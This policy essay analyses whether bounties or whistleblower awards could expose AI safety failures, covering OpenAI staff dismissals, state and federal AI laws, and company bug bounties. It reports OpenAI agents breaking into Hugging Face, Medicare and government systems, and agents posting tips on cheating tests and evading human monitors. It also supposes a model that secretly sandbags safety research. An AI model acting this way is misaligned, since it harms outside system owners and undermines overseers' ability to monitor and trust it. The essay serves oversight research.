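Confidentiality rules let a company object to many kinds of outside conversations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company complained that he had, among other things, talked to a think tank and messaged a friend about his view that governments would probably take over the most advanced AI projects. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that several dozen former colleagues agreed with Aschenbrenner that such conversations were normal at the company.

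Some insiders resign before speaking out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Members of Congress called for new rules in response, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). He was then due to testify to the New York City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported. A warning like this can change the political debate even if it identifies no violation, but it would not earn an award. Evidence of a specific violation might earn one, but confidentiality agreements cover that sort of information.

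### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the company suspected them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI replied publicly the next morning.

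OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what each person had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

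The researchers deny misconduct and believe that they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's commercial interests. Their individual stories differ:

- Korbak says that managers objected to the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job.
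- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported the mistake within minutes.

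The last two details come partly from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers and plainly side with the researchers. Published on 12 October, it objected that OpenAI had repeated its accusation without offering more evidence.

The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. It could have that effect whichever account is true. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for being frank with an evaluator it had invited. If OpenAI is right and the three did not knowingly break the rules, then specialists whose work involved outside safety groups misjudged what they could share, and a junior engineer would have reason to share nothing.

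Neither side describes the researchers as reporting a violation to a regulator, so no existing award programme would have covered what they did, and the dispute did not test a bounty. It matters for premise 3 because it shows that a developer can describe an employee's contact with outsiders as a security breach, and that it is hard for anyone else to judge whether the description is fair. An employee considering a tip would need to know in advance which documents they could hand over, and to whom.

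### What employees cannot report

Even an employee who is not afraid to speak up can report only what they have seen and understood. Large developers divide the work between teams, and staff may have no access to information held by other teams or senior managers. For example, someone who runs a dangerous-capability test may never learn whether executives read the result before approving a release, and someone who drafts the public safety report may not see the raw data.

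The Office of Rep. Casar sent OpenAI a list of questions that remain unanswered, and some would be hard for a single employee to answer. The office asked how often models gained unauthorised internet access during training or evaluation, and how often internally deployed models exceeded their authorised boundaries in the past year. An engineer might know about one such event, but only somebody with access to records from many teams could supply the totals, and perhaps nobody has ever added them up. The office also asked who classified the models involved in the Hugging Face incident under OpenAI's safety framework, on what date, and whether the required safeguards were in place. A single insider could answer this more easily, since a few people must know.

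Employees sometimes see evidence of a safety failure without recognising it. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The team did not grasp the significance at the time, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A bounty could not have led the team to report a breakout it had not recognised. It might have encouraged someone to report the messages, but only if the programme paid for early warning signs as well as proven violations.

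Other failures could escape both the staff and the company's automated monitoring. Suppose a model does slightly worse work whenever a task concerns safety research, and gives no sign of it. An employee looking at one failed task would have little chance of recognising the problem, because capable models often fail hard tasks and most of those failures are innocent. Researchers could measure the pattern only by setting the same kind of task many times, describing it as safety research in some cases and as ordinary work in others. Until somebody ran that experiment, which requires access to the model, computing power and a reason to suspect the problem, a whistleblower would have nothing to report.

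The problem could grow as models become harder to monitor. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that he was troubled by reports that the company's changes had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. Koch notes that OpenAI's own documentation describes the model as harder to monitor. If staff can no longer follow how a model reaches its decisions, they have less of an advantage over outsiders, and anything a bounty could persuade them to reveal is less valuable.

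### Insiders in the four test cases

Insider reports are most promising in case (a), the unreported accident. Shutting down a runaway agent and working out what it did would normally involve engineers, security staff, managers and probably lawyers, and would leave logs and messages behind. With so many people involved, a bounty needs to persuade only one of them, and management would struggle to work out who had talked. OpenAI's 2026 incidents are a partial exception, since staff did not understand the first signs. But Koch says the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. If so, people inside knew something worth reporting during those weeks, and no report from them became public.

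The withheld result in case (b) may be known to a much smaller group. Suppose six people saw the test showing that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon. An anonymous tip that quotes the result narrows the company's search to those six, and logs of who opened which file may narrow it further. Premise 1 holds, but anonymity offers little protection, so the reward would have to compensate for a high risk of exposure. An agency could reduce that risk by requesting the relevant records during a routine inspection, which would hide that it had received a tip.

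In case (c), the skipped test, the insider has to show that nobody ran the test. An evaluator knows that their own team didn't, but another team or an outside contractor might have. The people who know about all the testing tend to be managers or compliance staff, and a rule like the SEC's could delay their awards. But the first tip doesn't have to be conclusive. "My team was supposed to run this test and didn't" gives an investigator enough to demand the results, which the company won't have if nobody ran the test.

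If premise 1 requires insiders to know the answer already, case (d) fails it, because nobody does. Employees could still be good at looking for the answer, because they can test a model before its release, often without the safeguards that limit outsiders, and they know which results looked strange. But their employer controls the computers they would need and can see what they run. An employee who looks for a dangerous capability without the company's approval, hoping to sell the result to a regulator, has probably broken company rules before finding anything, even though the same search would be safety research if the company had approved it.

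## What outsiders can find without access

Outsiders can't read a developer's internal messages or test a model it hasn't released, but they can sometimes see how the model affects other people. During training and evaluation in 2026, some OpenAI agents acted on outside computer systems in ways the company had not intended. Four of these incidents became known in quite different ways.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who made it public | Time from event to publication | What OpenAI said |
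|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were | About 5 days, and about 10 before OpenAI named its models | An "unprecedented" incident |
| German programming wiki, from May | The wiki's moderator, who was deleting pages by June | Independent researchers and Reuters on 4 September | More than 3 months | Misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and not hacking |
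| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister on 23 September | 97 days | An apology for the access and for its slow response |
| US government websites, partly in May and June | Unclear, since OpenAI and outside researchers each found some of it | OpenAI and the researchers on 25 September | 3 to 4 months for the activity with known dates | Mostly routine research on public pages |

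No public account mentions a reward for any of these discoveries. Hugging Face was protecting its own servers, and the other outsiders were mostly safety researchers and volunteers.

### What gave the agents away

Hugging Face had the most direct evidence, because the agents were on its own machines. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Its security team had logged more than 17,000 events and tried to analyse them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands the team needed to examine. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how the team switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The team worked out that the attacker was an autonomous agent, and co-founder Thomas Wolf said it was browsing cybersecurity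 datasets rather than looking for anything a human thief could sell, but neither clue identified the developer.

The German site, DseWiki, was a largely dormant wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Over about two months, agents made more than 15,000 edits there, many of them tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. The moderator's deletions in June led to no public report. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), researchers discovered the edits in late August, when they went looking for unauthorised agents on the open internet. The researchers included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. They recognised the edits as the work of AI agents from their speed and intense focus on the kind of technical questions AI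 companies use in evaluations.

The original report's published data made it much easier for other people to search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing sites the report had missed. By 10 September, he and other volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation.

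A bounty that paid a fixed sum per website would have favoured the volunteers over the researchers who had worked out what to look for. A better bounty would pay most for discovering a new pattern and little for further examples. A reward might also have given the moderator a reason to ask in June who was writing all those pages, which could have revealed the incident two months earlier.

### From a trace to a developer

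A relator must identify a defendant, but it is often easier to show that an AI agent was present than to show whose agent it was.

About half the accounts on the wiki had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. The server logs were more useful. Much of the activity appeared to come from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees appeared to have visited the site repeatedly afterwards. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations connected to OpenAI web addresses.

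The researchers could show on their own that something had happened and that OpenAI was probably responsible, but they needed people inside the company to establish that it had known and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and four described internal resistance, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one, and confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. It also objected to the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

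Volunteers could not trace most of the later sites to any company. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had more success with US government websites. It reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The department found no sign that the attempt had any effect. Transluce also found agents misusing sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, but it could not clearly link some of this activity to OpenAI. It later found attempts to hack a Canadian government site and described the tactics as "consistent with" those of agents it had already attributed to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026).

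Even OpenAI did not immediately recognise its own agents. Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were investigating a breach of its own systems and asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, because the attacker who breached its systems had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two breaches were the same incident. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

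If this account is right, most of the ten-day delay came from ignorance rather than concealment, although staff had received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

Outsiders who find traces of an unknown developer's agent would do better under an award programme than under a qui tam law. They could give their evidence to an agency, which could demand records from cloud providers and AI companies. State officials have already used powers of this kind. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. Someone suing under a qui tam law would have to name a company before getting that help, and might name the wrong one.

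### What outsiders missed

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed its agent in the Medicare portal, a website that publishes statistics about Australia's universal health care system. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research medical spending, and on 18 June (19 June in Australia) the model got into non-public parts of the site. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

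The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first read it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced it (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Companies need time to establish the facts, but OpenAI emailed Services Australia before its investigation had settled them. In that email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it stated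 publicly that the model had retrieved some.

Outsiders still cannot check either version, because neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. Journalists at The Record studied archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access. The agent may therefore have used access that was open to everyone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether the episode counted as a hack. But this analysis came before OpenAI's fuller account, in which the model also ran commands on the server. A bounty hunter would need the logs to prove a violation.

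OpenAI has also decided for itself which victims to tell. Its agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the company did not tell the institute until 24 September. It said the activity fell below its disclosure thresholds because the information its agents retrieved appeared to be public, but did not explain what those thresholds were. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer.

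Outsiders indirectly helped expose the Medicare breach. After the Hugging Face incident, which Hugging Face had detected and published, OpenAI reviewed past activity and found the breach. In the weeks after that attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A bounty for the first discovery could therefore lead to the disclosure of failures that the finder never saw, although the finder would have trouble claiming a share of any penalties for them.

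### Evidence in chips and published documents

Outsiders have also uncovered possible violations of AI-related law by examining products. TechInsights, a research firm that takes electronics apart, found that an AI chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. US export controls restrict TSMC's sales of such chips to Huawei. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the matter to the US authorities. According to Grunewald, TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion.

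The evidence was solid but came late, because TechInsights needed a finished chip to examine. By the time TSMC reported the violation, millions of chips had gone to China. Grunewald estimates that an insider who came forward when TSMC had made only half of them could have received more than $150 million under the proposed export-control programme. TechInsights might have received nothing if that programme paid only individuals, as the SEC's does.

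Some outsiders, such as short sellers, can already profit from what they find, even if no regulator acts. Grunewald cites the short seller Hindenburg Research, which alleged that the server maker Supermicro had supplied products to a distributor in Russia despite sanctions. Short selling works less well against AI developers that are not listed on a stock exchange, and it gives nobody a reason to expose a danger that investors would ignore.

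In February 2026 The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's frontier AI law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its evidence came from documents that OpenAI had published. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that the company had released the model without them.

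OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said it had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that this one could not. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Anyone can compare the framework with the published safety report and argue about what the wording requires. Judging how independently the model could work is harder. Outsiders could test the released version, but OpenAI's conclusion also relied on indirect tests and the opinions of its staff. The complaint gave a regulator good reason to ask questions, but it didn't prove a violation. It took little work to prepare compared with the search for rogue agents, so a modest reward might be enough to attract many more such complaints, both good and bad.

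### What company bug bounties pay for

The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI launched on 25 March 2026 covers the hijacked agents described earlier, as well as agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways to evade account bans. Reports of other harmful behaviour by an agent must show plausible and material harm. OpenAI considers flaws outside these categories case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and the company could take specific steps to fix them.

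The programme began before all four incidents in the table, but it probably would not have paid for any of them. It covers OpenAI's products, but the model that entered the Medicare portal and the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack were internal experiments. OpenAI already knew about the wiki when the researchers found it, and companies rarely pay for reports of problems they have already found.

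Bounty payments are small. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI had paid for six vulnerabilities and that the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that few people know about the programme or that the company interprets its rules narrowly to save money.

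Companies pay more for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information, usually in closed programmes:

- OpenAI offered $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that could get a model to answer all five of its biological safety questions. The offer covered one model in one desktop product and lasted about three months. Applicants needed relevant experience and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.
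- Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that draw detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The aim is to test the filters that protect its models. It too requires relevant experience and a non-disclosure agreement. Its top reward for similar work was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025.
- Google pays up to $20,000, depending mainly on how serious the flaw is and how important the product is. Its highest priorities are AI systems that take harmful actions or leak sensitive data. It does not pay for jailbreaks that merely produce forbidden content.

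These programmes only partly suit case (d), the undiscovered capability. Someone who gets a model to answer five questions about biological weapons has shown that its safeguards can fail, but the company chose those questions because it already suspected the danger. If a tester discovers that a model is good at something nobody thought to ask about, no category may cover it.

### Who controls the results

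Companies have sound reasons for wanting reports in private. A working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is dangerous, and publishing it before the company has a fix would give it to everyone. Developers also report privately when they find flaws in others' products. When OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, OpenAI told the vendor privately so that it could fix it. Narrow rules are also practical, because staff can act on a report only if they can reproduce the problem. OpenAI gives a similar reason for excluding most forbidden content, which it calls "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

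But these arguments apply mainly to the method. A company could keep a jailbreak's wording secret and still publish how many serious flaws people had reported, what kind of harm each could cause and how long each took to fix. The forum post complains that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI has accepted or rejected, or why, so they cannot tell whether it treats people fairly. It recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed.

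The rule that an attack must work at least half the time is also open to objection. It makes sense for an ordinary software fault, where an unreliable report wastes engineers' time, but the author points out that for a weapon, a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt.

A non-disclosure agreement gives the company much more control. In conventional software security, a researcher whose report doesn't lead to a fix can usually publish it after a reasonable wait, and companies know this. A tester who has signed away that right cannot apply the same pressure. Testers who rely on invitations also have reason not to annoy the company. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made a similar point to Nolan about METR, whose access to OpenAI depends on the company's goodwill. When OpenAI asked METR and another research group to analyse the Hugging Face breach,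 it restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Someone other than the developer could fund the bounty. The forum post mentions a proposal for outside organisations to offer large rewards to people who expose major AI risks that companies are keeping private. An independent funder could set a wider scope and publish the results. But it could not give hunters access to an internal model or release them from agreements they had already signed.

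### Which failures leave a trace

In case (a), the unreported accident, outsiders have a good chance of discovering what happened if the agent reaches somebody else's computer. The victim may have logs, and an agent that posts on public websites leaves evidence that strangers can read. It is less certain that they will discover it quickly. Hugging Face noticed within days, but Services Australia learned of its breach only when OpenAI wrote to it. If the damage stays inside the company, outsiders have nothing to find. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The public knows this because OpenAI chose to include it in a technical report.

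An outsider can spot the skipped test in case (c) when the company's documents contradict each other or leave an obvious gap, such as when a framework promises a test that the safety report never mentions. But if the report falsely states that staff ran the test, only someone with access to the records can disprove it. A law that punished omissions but rarely caught false statements would give a dishonest company a reason to lie.

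Outsiders can do least about the withheld result in case (b). If the company releases the model, a skilled tester may rediscover the capability, but this would not show that the company had already found it and withheld the result. If the model stays internal, outsiders may learn of the capability only through an accident. For example, they learned from the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could break into another company's production servers.

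Release matters just as much for case (d). Thousands of people can probe a public model, and a bounty could direct some of them towards dangers that the developer has not considered. But they would be testing the version with its safeguards on, and might miss what a helpful-only version could do. A hunter would need access as well as a reward to find an undiscovered capability in a model that never leaves the company.

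## Which AI safety failures break a law

Someone who exposes a safety failure can earn a share of a penalty only if the failure breaks a law that carries one (premise 2). In the United States, many failures break no such law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no broad federal rule requires developers to disclose alarming capabilities or deceptive behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the episode also involves a data breach, consumer harm, an effect on investors or an industry-specific reporting rule.

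### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Much of the wording is identical in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Most duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

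The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market and puts extra duties on the most capable ones. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Mostly from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
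| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code also write a framework |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same | No misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
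| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Private suits over safety violations | No | No | No | None under the Act |
| Whom the whistleblower clause covers | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No clause | Same as California | Workers generally, including contractors and former staff |
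| Reward | None | None | None | None |

None of these laws rewards whistleblowers with money or lets a private person sue for the penalty. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits over violations. California's law has no such provision, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

To add a bounty, a state would have to let relators sue or set aside part of the penalty for people who send tips. Illinois would also have to redirect the money, because its law sends all penalties to a fund that the attorney general controls. New York would have less to share than under its original penalties. A developer could originally have owed up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for each one after that, but the state cut both maximums by 90 percent before the law took effect, according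 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The European fines are far larger. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, but the person who reported the violation would get none of that.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

The three state laws penalise large developers for making false statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to publish or send required documents, report serious incidents or follow their own safety frameworks. The penalty for not following a framework matters most for bounties, because it makes a company's promises legally binding.

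But the company decides what to promise. Its framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it manages the risks of internal use, but none of the three laws specifies a test that every developer must run. A company can also rewrite its framework, for example to drop an expensive test, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

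Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. That choice would matter more if the state paid bounties. The more precisely a company describes its tests, the easier it is for an employee to prove that it skipped one. Bounties would therefore give companies a reason to make vague promises, so a state should set a minimum level of detail before offering them.

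California's law requires every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that lied about its model's ability to help make biological weapons would break the law without owing a penalty, so there would be no money to share with whoever exposed the lie.

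### What the whistleblower clauses protect

California's clause covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). These employees can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

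Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. An engineer on a product team is protected for reporting that the company broke SB 53, but may not be protected for reporting a danger if the company broke no law.

The clause also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside safety organisations, so it would not protect an employee who took concerns only to an evaluator such as METR.

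The protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

Illinois copied much of this clause and also changed its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor reports that Connecticut adopted similar protections, which took effect in October 2026. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's general whistleblower law is unusual among the states because it does not limit protection to reports of legal violations.

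Even after a successful report, the public might learn little. California exempts employees' reports and developers' incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its attorney general will publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports. Outsiders can report incidents to the state's emergency office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to read the rest.

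### Proposals in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover more kinds of danger than California law does. The bill would protect reports of violations of federal law and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI notes that it would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model.

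Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hugging Face breach. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, who could not have pointed to a violation. Federal law has long used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

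AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because the bill does not define it. Under that wording, an employee might be right about a danger but unable to show that the company had handled it badly, especially if managers kept their response secret.

The bill does not provide for awards. Its remedies are reinstatement, back pay and compensation for damages, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), a co-sponsor. Congress could not simply add awards funded by penalties, because many of the dangers the bill covers involve no violation of law, so there would be no penalty to fund an award. The government could pay for those warnings from its own budget, but it would then need another way to decide how much to pay for each one.

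In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require transparency and incident reports, protect employee whistleblowers and create a role for independent bodies that verify developers' claims, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It offers employees protection rather than payment, so it does not appear to create a bounty either. A separate House bill in July adopted the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

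The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, which could override all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state bounty tied to those laws would then have no violations to reward. But replacing state duties with federal ones could help a federal bounty, because Congress could attach it to a single set of nationwide penalties.

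*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another approach, which senators were working on in September 2026. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. The duty of care would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the final law attached a penalty, this duty could cover failures that no company had promised to avoid. However, a breach would be harder for an employee to recognise than a missed 72-hour deadline, because people can disagree about what is reasonable.

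### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

These commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline owes no fine that could fund a bounty. An employee who revealed that a company's new safety team existed only on paper might embarrass the company but would not earn anything.

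The Accord could still matter indirectly if companies repeat its promises elsewhere. If a large developer wrote the same commitment into its published safety framework, California law would require the developer to keep it. A company that falsely told customers it had kept the commitment might be guilty of deception, which the Federal Trade Commission can punish, as Merken and Scarcella explain. But neither law offers a reward. A reward would be possible only if the false statement reached a government customer or an investor.

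### False promises to government customers

The False Claims Act already pays people who expose unsafe technology if the seller misled the government about it. The best model for AI is the case of Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with cybersecurity flaws. The Justice Department alleged that for several years the company had lacked an adequate security programme and had falsely claimed that its software met recognised standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, started the case with a qui tam suit and received $1.9 million, about 19 percent of the settlement. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable.

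The department argued that agencies had paid for secure products and received insecure ones, whether or not anyone had hacked a machine. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that sold a model to a federal agency after falsely stating that the model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards were hard to bypass.

Besides showing that a statement was false, a relator would have to prove that the developer knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The statement must also have been material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government's continuing to pay in full despite knowing about a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material. The relator's case would therefore be considerably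 weaker if an agency kept using a model after learning that the developer had skipped a safety test.

The amount a relator can recover also depends on the model's price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. An agency that pays $1 cannot easily show a large loss, and tripling the price would give $3 plus the penalty for each false claim. Larger contracts could support larger damages. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

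The government could make this route much more useful without a new statute. Agencies could use their contracts to require that developers follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that knowingly broke the requirement and still billed the government could then face a qui tam suit if the requirement was material. States such as California, New York and Illinois could do something similar, since their false claims laws also allow qui tam suits. Neither approach would reach a model used only internally unless the contract covered the company's conduct as well as its product.

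### Misleading investors and silencing employees

The SEC's award programme also already rewards people who report violations of securities law. The ban on securities fraud covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, with deceiving investors about its technology.

Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to Merken and Scarcella. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections may cover staff at listed companies with AI products, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

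Investors' concerns can differ from safety concerns. If a developer told investors that it had fixed a serious flaw when it had not, the lie might be securities fraud. But a model's unexpected skill at finding software vulnerabilities could make the company more valuable, so investors who had not heard about it might have no complaint, even if the public had good reason to worry. The best cases for an SEC award would involve false statements about safety that affected sales, legal risk or the company's ability to release a product.

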